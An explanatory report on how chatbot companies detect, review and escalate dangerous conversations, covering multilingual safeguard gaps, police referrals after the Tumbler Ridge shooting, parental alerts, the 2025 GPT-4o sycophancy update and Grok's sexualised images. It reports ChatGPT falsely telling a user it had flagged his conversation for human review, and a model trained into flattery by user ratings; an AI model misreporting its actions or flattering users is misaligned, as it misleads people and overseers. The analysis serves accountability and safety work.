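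The leading chatbots run on much stronger models than the ones the institutes tested, and their error rates are probably lower. But the test also left out suicide and self-harm, which may be the largest source of serious cases at OpenAI. Refusing to explain money laundering is the right response in any country, but someone in crisis needs a reply that sounds caring in their own language and the number of a helpline that exists where they live. A good score on refusals is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would respond to that person.

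### Why safeguards weaken

Models have less to learn from in languages with little digital text, which researchers call low-resource languages. They fill the gaps with what they have learned from other languages, mostly English, and may apply assumptions from English about what counts as a threat or an insult.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines three small open models in 23 languages and argues that they recognise harmful requests internally even in low-resource languages, but often fail to refuse them. If larger models work the same way, a company could improve their behaviour in a language without first teaching them what is dangerous.

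A shortage of text cannot explain everything, though. Japanese has a huge amount of digital text, yet it had the highest rate of disagreement in the institutes' test, while Swahili had one of the lowest. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The experts also blame companies for keeping user data to themselves and investing little in markets that earn them little. The study argues that more data would not be enough, because the models and the software that prepares text for them are designed around English.

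Dialects and mixed languages add to the difficulty. Many people switch languages mid-sentence or type Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters, and a system that selects a classifier by language may then choose the wrong one. The models in the institutes' test sometimes mixed languages themselves. When asked in Telugu about someone's parents, one replied in a mix of Telugu and English and invented a story about a film star.

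English-speaking reviewers who read machine translations are a poor substitute for fluent reviewers, because translation loses slang and changes tone. English-speaking teenagers write "unalive" to get around filters for words like "kill", and a literal translation of similar slang in another language may make no sense to a reviewer. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people judged whether Mandarin posts broke Facebook's rules, and those who read English translations saw the harm differently from native speakers who read the originals.

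Test sets have the same problem because most are first written in English. When Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts, the machine translation repeatedly switched to Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Some prompts were also no longer valid tests when the evaluators judged the answers under Canadian law. Even a well-translated prompt is what an English speaker would ask, so it may miss the local rumours and insults that matter most.

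A model that writes a language badly can look safe. *AfriGuard* (2026), which presents a set of tests in ten African languages, warns that garbled output can pass for a refusal because it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Garbled output also wouldn't help a suicidal user. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring which of two ready-made answers a model assigns a higher probability, without having it write anything. This gives a clearer view of the model's preferences, but a company also needs to know what its users will read.

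### Do multilingual models solve the problem?

There is a good argument that Facebook's history no longer applies. In 2018 a company had to build classifiers for each language more or less from scratch, and for Burmese it first had to convert the fonts. A modern language model can already read Burmese, and its safety training in English carries over at least partly to other languages. On this view, a company gets most of the protection without doing separate work for each language.

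Much of the evidence supports this. One of the two models in the institutes' test officially supported only English, yet neither model's overall score fell to 60% or below in any language. Larger models also have a smaller gap in basic competence between English and low-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* rates correctness on a scale of 1 to 5, and gives an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4.48 in English and an average of 2.67 in low-resource languages. The 70-billion-parameter version scores 4.80 and 4.01, so the gap shrinks by more than half. Classifiers can also be trained on several languages at once. *AfriGuard* describes a small model, trained on both English and African languages, that sorts safe text from unsafe, though it does better in English.

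But the protection is uneven, as the range from 1.2% to 37% shows, and small losses compound when one model screens cases for another. In the earlier example, the classifier and the reasoning model together caught 81% of real cases. If each catches only 70% of the real cases it sees in another language, together they catch 49%.

A company also cannot tell in which languages its safeguards have fallen behind without asking people who speak them. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) has a native speaker check a sample of an automated judge's verdicts before trusting it in Somali. Multilingual models have made safeguards much cheaper to build, but someone fluent still has to test them in each language and handle the hard cases.

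### When few flags mean weak detection

Suppose a language accounts for 5% of a chatbot's traffic, 1% of its flags and 0.5% of its reviewers. A manager who looks only at the flags might conclude that people who use the language break the rules less often than other users, and that the language has nearly enough reviewers.

Suppose a company has 60,000 flags a week and 400 reviewers. At ten minutes a flag and 30 productive hours a week, each reviewer can handle 180 flags, so overall utilisation is a comfortable 83%. But one language has 600 of those flags and only two of the reviewers, who can handle 360 between them. Their utilisation is 167%, and their backlog grows by 240 flags a week, too few to show up in the company's average.

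Relative to its traffic, the language produces about a fifth as many flags as other languages. Its users might be safer, for instance because most of them are students who use the chatbot for homework, or the classifier might be missing most of the dangerous conversations.

A company could test how well its classifier works in another language by asking native speakers to write 200 realistic conversations that should be flagged, then running them through the classifier. If it catches only 30 of them, but 160 of 200 similar conversations in English, its recall is 15% in that language and 80% in English.

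The company can then estimate the number of real cases from the flags:

real cases = flags × precision ÷ recall

If half of the 600 flags are correct, they contain 300 real cases. At 80% recall, there would be 375 real cases a week in total, but at 15% recall there would be 2,000, and the company would miss 1,700 of them.

A classifier that worked as well as the English one would produce about 3,200 flags in this language, or roughly 5% of the company's total, which matches the language's share of traffic. Reviewing them would take 18 people at full capacity, or 22 at 80% utilisation. The company would estimate from its present flags that it needed four or five.

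The mistake tends to perpetuate itself. Classifiers improve when reviewers label real examples, so a language with two overworked reviewers yields few examples and its classifier stays weak. The weak classifier then flags little, which seems to justify having so few reviewers. With a chatbot, user reports are unlikely to correct the problem.

The test measures only how well the classifier handles conversations that native speakers thought to write, and real users may express themselves differently. A random sample of real conversations would better reflect how users write. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a sample of 20,000 users should include about 30 cases of suicidal planning. Violent threats are too rare to find this way, so the company would have to rely mainly on the written tests for those.

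### Entering a new language

The company should first measure traffic by language, using the text people write, since many leave the menus in English. Automatic language detection makes more mistakes on slang, short messages and mixed languages, so native speakers should check a sample, as Tonneau and colleagues had them do. The company should count dialects separately where speakers of one struggle to understand another.

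Next, the company ranks languages by traffic and by the risk of violence where people speak them. Ranking by traffic alone would have put Burmese low on Facebook's list, although it urgently needed attention. A language should move up the list if its speakers live in a country with recent ethnic killings or a tense election coming, even if few users speak it.

The company then has native speakers test every safeguard separately: the chatbot's own replies, the classifier, the reasoning model and the messages for people in crisis. They should write the tests themselves and include slang, dialects and mixed languages. They should also score whether each reply is safe separately from whether it makes sense, so that gibberish does not count as a refusal. Tech Policy Press' *How measurement can fix content moderation's language equity gap* recommends measuring both how well prepared a language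 is for moderation and how moderation performs in it, compared with other languages.

Finding people to do this may be easier than companies assume. The Social Science Research Council summarises a study of four low-resource languages in which local researchers had already collected and labelled text in particular dialects, often with help from friends and students. Many felt that technology companies ignored them.

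Some of the people who write the tests could become reviewers. Round-the-clock coverage takes about six reviewers per language, however few flags there are. The company also needs a crisis helpline in each country where it has many speakers of the language. Someone should call each helpline to check its hours and whether it answers in that language, and call again every few months, because services close and numbers change.

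Finally, the company sets minimum requirements for promoting the product in the language. It might require that the classifier reaches at least 90% of its English recall, that six fluent reviewers are in place, and that a helpline has answered a test call. Promotion would include advertising, a cheap local subscription, or a deal with a phone company like the ones that brought Myanmar onto Facebook. People will start using the chatbot without any marketing, so the same requirements should also apply once the language reaches a certain share of traffic.

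The cost looks manageable for the largest languages. Six reviewers in each of 50 languages would cost $30 million a year at the $100,000 each assumed earlier, and many of these 300 people would live in countries where wages are much lower. Heavily used languages would need more reviewers, but the general staffing estimate includes them. The teams can hire at the same time, so staffing 50 languages need not take 50 times as long as staffing one.

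Hundreds of smaller languages would remain, and a team of six would have almost nothing to do for most of them. For these languages, the company could lower the classifier's threshold, have the reasoning model read the extra flags, and pay a few fluent speakers to be on call for the worst cases. These speakers would respond more slowly than a full team, and the company would know less about what it missed.

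## Escalating signs of violence or suicide

A reviewer who finds a dangerous conversation must then decide whether anyone outside the company needs to know. In 2025 OpenAI chose not to tell the police about a user who went on to kill eight people. The company has since explained the decision and changed its rules.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) attributes these figures to the Canadian police. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence on 26 February to describe what had happened.

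OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided that the user had broken the rules. OpenAI shut down her account but did not contact the police, because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

She also used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back failed to detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the banned user had opened the account or what she had written there.

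Detection and review worked in this case. Software picked out one account among hundreds of millions, a person read the conversations, and the company banned the account. The letter gives no indication that a backlog delayed the flag, so a larger team might well have made the same decision. The failures came later, in the threshold for telling the police and the check for returning users.

Each failure made the other worse. A ban without a referral leaves a possibly dangerous person at large, and the company can no longer see what she writes. Reviewers are supposed to consider a user's earlier behaviour, but if she returns unrecognised on a new account, they have none to consider. A remark that would alarm them from someone already banned over violence may then look ordinary.

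The letter does not describe the conversations, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable at the time. They presumably see many people who write about violence and never act on it. No one can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months, but a report of disturbing chats may not have given them grounds to do much. But O'Leary conceded that OpenAI would refer the same account under its present criteria.

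That concession also suggests that OpenAI failed to recheck closed cases when it changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. If so, there was a period before the shooting when OpenAI would have reported this account had it been new, but it had already closed the case under the old rules. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should review recently closed cases. A first pass over 100,000 old bans would cost $10,000 at the ten cents a case assumed earlier for a reasoning model.

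### The revised criteria

OpenAI's old threshold required evidence of planning. The current threshold is an imminent and credible risk, which does not depend on a stated target, means or time. This suits the way people use chatbots, because someone who has already chosen a school and has a gun at home has no reason to ask ChatGPT about either, and may talk only about their grievance.

Without a stated plan, the reviewer has to infer the risk from other signs, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions. The structured criteria that OpenAI's investigators apply should limit such disagreement. Assessors using such criteria generally all answer the same questions, such as whether the person has a grievance against someone in particular, can get a weapon, or has rehearsed an attack. OpenAI's public descriptions do not include its questions, so outsiders cannot compare them with those that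 police or schools use.

The word "imminent" is still a problem. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense when the reviewers read the conversations. If OpenAI would refer that account today, it must be reading the word loosely, and a reviewer who read it strictly could repeat the mistake. The standard would be clearer if the likelihood and severity of violence determined whether the company refers an account, and imminence determined how quickly.

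American law may explain why the word has survived. The Stored Communications Act allows the providers it covers to give the authorities a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It isn't clear that the act covers chatbots, but a cautious lawyer would probably write the criteria as if it did.

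O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the Canadian ministers had asked. The company would get better at catching banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence, and do more to direct people in distress to local helplines. As with Facebook's hiring in Myanmar, a government extracted these commitments after people had died, although OpenAI had started revising its criteria before that meeting.

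### What 200 referrals show

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day, in its 30 October post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to an arrest, or the total for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post did not give the number of banned accounts.

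The two most useful missing figures are the earlier referral total and the number of accounts banned over violence. OpenAI says it has made its criteria more flexible, and a jump in referrals after the change would be some evidence that its decisions had changed too. The number of bans would show how often the company bans someone without reporting them, as it did in June 2025. For example, 200 referrals would mean that OpenAI reported half of these users if it had banned 400, but only one in 200 if it had banned 40,000.

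The post claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a man in Brazil whom the authorities released on 13 August after 54 days in custody. He must have been detained around 20 June, before the quarter started, so his case cannot be among the 200, but it does show that a referral can lead to an arrest.

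OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, and the company has promised a new one every six months. It is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but as Rijo points out, the company has not committed to any particular figures, so it could leave out how many referrals it made in each country.

The October post also introduced a much milder step than a referral. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT has to end several of the user's chats for fixating on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Software can do this at any hour and for any number of accounts. But during a pause, as after a ban, the company can't see what the person writes, and the person is no less angry. It would make sense for every pause to also send the conversations to a reviewer.

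### The Brazilian case and the cost of being wrong

The man in Brazil is a 36-year-old farmer from the state of Espírito Santo. Authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. On his release, he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. Rijo takes this account from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so some details may have changed in the retelling.

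The published facts do not show whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail for nearly two months over things he would never have done.

His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious fault but easy to fix. The replies could show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that it had encouraged him. Omitting them mainly protects the company, although sharing less of a conversation usually protects the user's privacy.

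With a lower threshold, the company would refer more would-be attackers to the police, but also more people who would not have attacked. Suppose one in five of 200 referrals concerns someone who would otherwise have attacked. The police then have a chance to stop 40 attacks, and 160 other people come under suspicion. If the company lowers its threshold until it makes 2,000 referrals, it might reach 80 attackers, or one in every 25 referrals. The company should judge the change by the 1,800 additional referrals, of which only 40, or one in 45, would concern an attacker.

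Whether 44 mistaken referrals are acceptable for a chance to stop one attack depends largely on what the police do next. Many people would accept them if an officer has a quiet talk with the person and leaves, but far fewer would if the person spends 54 days in custody. A threshold that is reasonable in one country can therefore be reckless in another where the police respond more harshly.

The worry that referrals would overwhelm the police seems weaker. If each referral took ten hours of police work, 2,000 a quarter would occupy about 50 officers worldwide. In the earlier example, about 21,700 cases a week passed both models and reached human reviewers, and only 45% of them were real. If the company referred them all without using its own judgement, investigating them would take more than 7,000 officers, and the police would probably soon stop opening the reports.

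Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint. Many people have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they would never act on. As with suicidal thoughts, some would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought it could lead to a police visit. A person with real plans might switch to an open-weight model on a home computer, where no company monitors the conversations.

Some people would also trigger reports maliciously. Anyone who can get into a former partner's account can type threats under the partner's name, and the police would go to the partner's home. Reviewers should look for signs of this, such as a login from a new device just before the threats began.

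### When the danger is to the user

For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT's replies rather than referrals. Privacy is one reason to be wary of sending the police. Another is that officers who arrive at the home of someone in crisis may be armed and know little about the person, and the encounter can turn deadly. Adler mentions a distressed ChatGPT user who died in April 2025 in what he calls suicide by cop.

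OpenAI can also alert linked parents by email, text message or push notification. The alerts contain only what a parent needs to support the child, and parents cannot read the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could get similar alerts.

A parent gets an alert only if the company recognises the account as a teenager's, the parent has linked to it, the software detects the danger, and a reviewer agrees. Suppose parents have linked to 40% of teenagers' accounts, the software detects 80% of crises, and reviewers confirm 90% of those. Even if every alert went out immediately, parents would hear about only 29% of crises. In this example, persuading more parents to link their accounts would do more good than perfecting the software.

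Alerting a parent can also do harm. Some teenagers are suicidal because of a parent, and others may be hiding something, such as their sexuality, that a parent would punish them for. These risks aren't always clear from a conversation, which is a good reason to have a person read it before the alert is sent, even though that takes time.

### The test of parental alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so after the launch it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but the group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off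 it.

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. None triggered an alert. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that some of the conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to the headline of a 2026 Tech Times UK article.

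The figure of two in 450 does not measure recall, because one conversation can contain dozens of prompts but should lead to one alert at most, and some prompts may not have deserved an alert at all. The result for the new accounts is more informative, because each of them should have produced an alert and none did.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing happened before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). If OpenAI is right about the delay, the test is weaker evidence about accounts that families have used for months, but the delay cannot explain the failures Siegel described. The delay is also a hazard, because a parent who sets up an account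 during a crisis may assume that the alerts are already working.

Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. That would be a sensible way to avoid false alarms, since one dark remark may be a joke or a song lyric. But it would also miss a teenager who opens a new account on the night of a crisis, much as a new account hid the Tumbler Ridge killer's history.

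After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to offer crisis resources in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should. OpenAI countered that its own, larger dataset showed hotline information reaching more users under 18 during the same period. Both could be true, because the number of times ChatGPT displays a hotline doesn't measure how many crises it misses. That number can rise because ChatGPT recognises more crises or because more teenagers are having them.

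The system does not cover teenagers who claim to be adults until OpenAI's age prediction identifies them as minors. Age prediction never did so in the group's tests over many days, even when the testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged this. OpenAI told Fried that age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection.

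Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules for children, and its testing institute takes some money from technology companies, including some whose products it tests. The test prompts came from adults playing teenagers in crisis. OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take, but so far it has mainly disputed the method.

### An escalation that never happened

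A user who asks for help may not reach a person any more easily than one whom software has to detect. ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, and later falsely assured him that it was escalating his conversation. When he asked about the status of his report a few hours after that assurance, ChatGPT answered that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

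Adler established that none of this was possible. ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a reviewer or see whether OpenAI's software had flagged it. OpenAI confirmed this to him by email. The man who died in April 2025 had the similar misconception that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, warned that others might not escape in time, and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote back that this was a serious report and asked for someone in trust and safety or the legal department. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes. He tried once more, with files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had understood.

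Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who receive a huge number of questions and mostly have no training in dealing with people in crisis. But they failed to escalate the case, and that failure would have been easy to prevent. Support staff only need to recognise words such as "psychological harm" and know which team to send the message to, without resolving the case themselves. A language model could probably sort these messages well.

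Adler also recommends giving the chatbot an accurate list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. OpenAI could also make the promise true by letting ChatGPT offer a button that sends the conversation to a reviewer. If one in 100,000 weekly users pressed it, OpenAI would receive 12,000 reports each week and need 67 reviewers to handle them at ten minutes each. Some reports would be frivolous, but people who ask for review probably need it more often than those a classifier flags, and the button would supply some of the user reports that chatbots otherwise lack.

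### What California requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is one of the first to regulate how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. It took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT seems to fit that description, though OpenAI could argue that people use it mainly for work and study.

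The operator of such a chatbot must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm that could endanger users, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals the chatbot made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

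The law does not require a person to read the conversation, a company to alert parents, or anyone to call the police. A company could comply and still have no one on duty at night. Like OpenAI's figure for hotline displays, the annual count will omit cases where the chatbot should have made a referral but didn't. The right to sue may have more effect. If ChatGPT does miss a quarter of the crises it should recognise, some of the affected users may live in California, and their lawyers will ask for evidence of how well OpenAI tested its protocol.

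### Who decides, how fast and which police

Every company has to make its own arrangements beyond what the law requires. The table gives one possible set, with illustrative time limits that start when a case is flagged. A limit that started when a reviewer opened the case would not count any time the case spent in the backlog.

| Situation | Who decides | Time limit | Usual step |
|---|---|---|---|
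| Attack seems likely within a day | The investigator on duty | 15 minutes | Phone the police |
| Credible risk of violence, no sign of timing | An investigator and a behavioural expert | 24 hours | Written referral to the police |
| Fixation on violence, no sign of preparation | A reviewer | 3 days | Pause the account and review it again later |
| Teenager in acute distress, parent linked | A reviewer | 30 minutes | Alert the parent |
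| Adult in acute distress | The chatbot, with a reviewer if its replies went wrong | Seconds | Crisis line and, if the user has named one, a trusted contact |

One person should be able to make the most urgent referrals alone, because convening a committee overnight would take too long. Someone else can check the decision the next day. Slower cases allow time for a second opinion, which matters most when the first reviewer decides against a referral, because no one complains about a missed referral until someone is hurt, while a user who gets an unjustified police visit may complain. After Tumbler Ridge, an obvious rule would be to require a different investigator to read the case whenever a company bans someone over violence without telling the police.

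None of this needs a large team. If OpenAI's investigators examine ten cases for each one they refer, and spend two hours on each, the current 200 referrals a quarter require about ten people. Staffing a single position around the clock already takes five or six. Ten times as many referrals, at the same ratio, would require about 100 investigators, which would cost $10 million a year at the $100,000 each assumed earlier. OpenAI's review team may be too small for its other work, but growth in users is unlikely to make this part unaffordable.

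Night cover is easy to neglect because most nights nothing urgent happens. Facebook's staff for Myanmar were asleep in Australia when most of the dangerous posts appeared. A chatbot company has users in every time zone, so it is always evening for some of them. It can employ people on different continents or pay people to work nights. It also needs an investigator, a behavioural expert and a lawyer on call.

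The investigator also has to know whom to call. Dialling 911 in San Francisco reaches a local dispatcher, who can do little for a town in British Columbia. The user's internet address usually shows the country but often not the town, and a virtual private network can disguise both. Payment details help locate subscribers, but most people use ChatGPT for free. The company should therefore keep a tested phone number for a national police contact in each country where it has many users, and that contact can find the right local force.

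OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI and then a ministry before reaching the people who arrested him. That route spares the company from judging which foreign officials to trust with a user's private conversations. But it could take too long if a child is in immediate danger, which is the main argument for direct contacts like those OpenAI promised Canada.

In some countries the company should hesitate to contact the authorities at all. A user who writes that he wants the president dead may be dangerous, or he may be a dissident venting in what he believes is private. In a dictatorship, a referral could get him tortured. The company needs to decide in advance which governments it will not send such cases to, and which cases need a senior lawyer's approval first, because an investigator with 15 minutes to act has no time to work that out.

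## Responding when the product itself causes harm

Police referrals and parental alerts deal with one user at a time, but a fault in a new model or feature can reach every user within hours. The company then has to change or withdraw the product, and the amount of harm depends largely on how long that takes.

Four times are worth measuring: how long the company takes to detect the harm, decide what to do, contain the harm, and disclose what happened. Detection time runs from the start of the harm until the company knows about it, and the other three follow. The public record is detailed enough to estimate all four for two incidents, one at OpenAI and one at X.

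### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model learns to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

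The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people preferred it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, came back to it more often. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the model had just learned to earn them.

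Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the model by hand and said it felt off. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the employees are right, staff had identified sycophancy before launch. In either case, OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

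OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether to open a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that the update had failed. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI published its full explanation on Friday 2 May.

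OpenAI rolled back the update fairly quickly, but the version it restored was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and the restored model, released in late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose that model's gains in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks's delusions began in May, after the rollback. OpenAI took until August, more than four months after the March update, to contain the problem by replacing the default model with a less validating one, GPT-5.

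OpenAI promised that bad behaviour such as sycophancy or deception could block a launch even if the metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testers' findings, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes address what went wrong, but the post set no deadlines.

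### Grok's images of real people

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owned at the time. Anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests rose sharply.

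*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase. At 20 seconds per image, checking the later images as they appeared would have taken more than 600 full-time reviewers.

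There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of an estimated 4.6 million images is about 3 million.

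The two estimates differ mainly because the Center also counted images of men and children, and of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error hardly affects the Center's total, but it matters more for its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. The true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. In a third count, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, not far below the 200,000 a day that the Times estimate implies.

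None of these methods could establish consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which goes further than the sample supports. Some users presumably edited photos of themselves, but even if those made up half the images, more than a million would remain.

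X restricted Grok in steps, and each step left a way around it.

| Date (2026) | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can get images from Grok's account on X | Paying users, and the separate Grok app, which remained free |
| 14 January | Grok's account stops putting real people in revealing clothing, for all users; X blocks such images within X in countries where they are illegal | The Grok app and website |
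| By 22 January | Grok's account ignores most requests for bikinis | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits; sexual images made privately in the app and on the website |

The first restriction, described in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), reduced the volume sharply but limited requests by user rather than by content. xAI's reason, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The second restriction addressed the content, but Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the following morning.

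Blocking new images also doesn't remove the old ones. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok was still sexualising photos even when users told it the people in them had not consented.

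### What regulators did

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on the 10th and Malaysia on the 11th. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, hours before X's second restriction. The timing suggests this pressure worked, although X was also facing a public outcry.

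The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October and had still not reached even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case does not cover the company that makes the chatbot.

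The EU opened its own case on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X submitted a risk assessment before it added Grok's features. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The EU case was still open in December, when a new European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

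Canada was the first to finish investigating, and in June its privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. The tool came out in July 2025, but the companies did not complete its privacy assessment until March 2026, according to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*. The commissioner recommended suspending the image generator altogether but could not compel the companies to do it. He asked for stronger powers, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

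### The four times compared

In the table, the time to detect runs from the rollout of the ChatGPT update on 24 April and from the surge in Grok requests on 31 December. The other times run from when the company knew about the problem, which for X was 5 January at the latest, when Ofcom contacted it.

| | ChatGPT update | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 days | 5 days at most |
| Decide | Same day | 3 to 4 days |
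| Contain | Hours for the new prompt, 2 days for the rollback | 9 days for Grok's account on X; still incomplete in October |
| Disclose | 5 days for a full account | 17 days until outsiders published estimates of the total |

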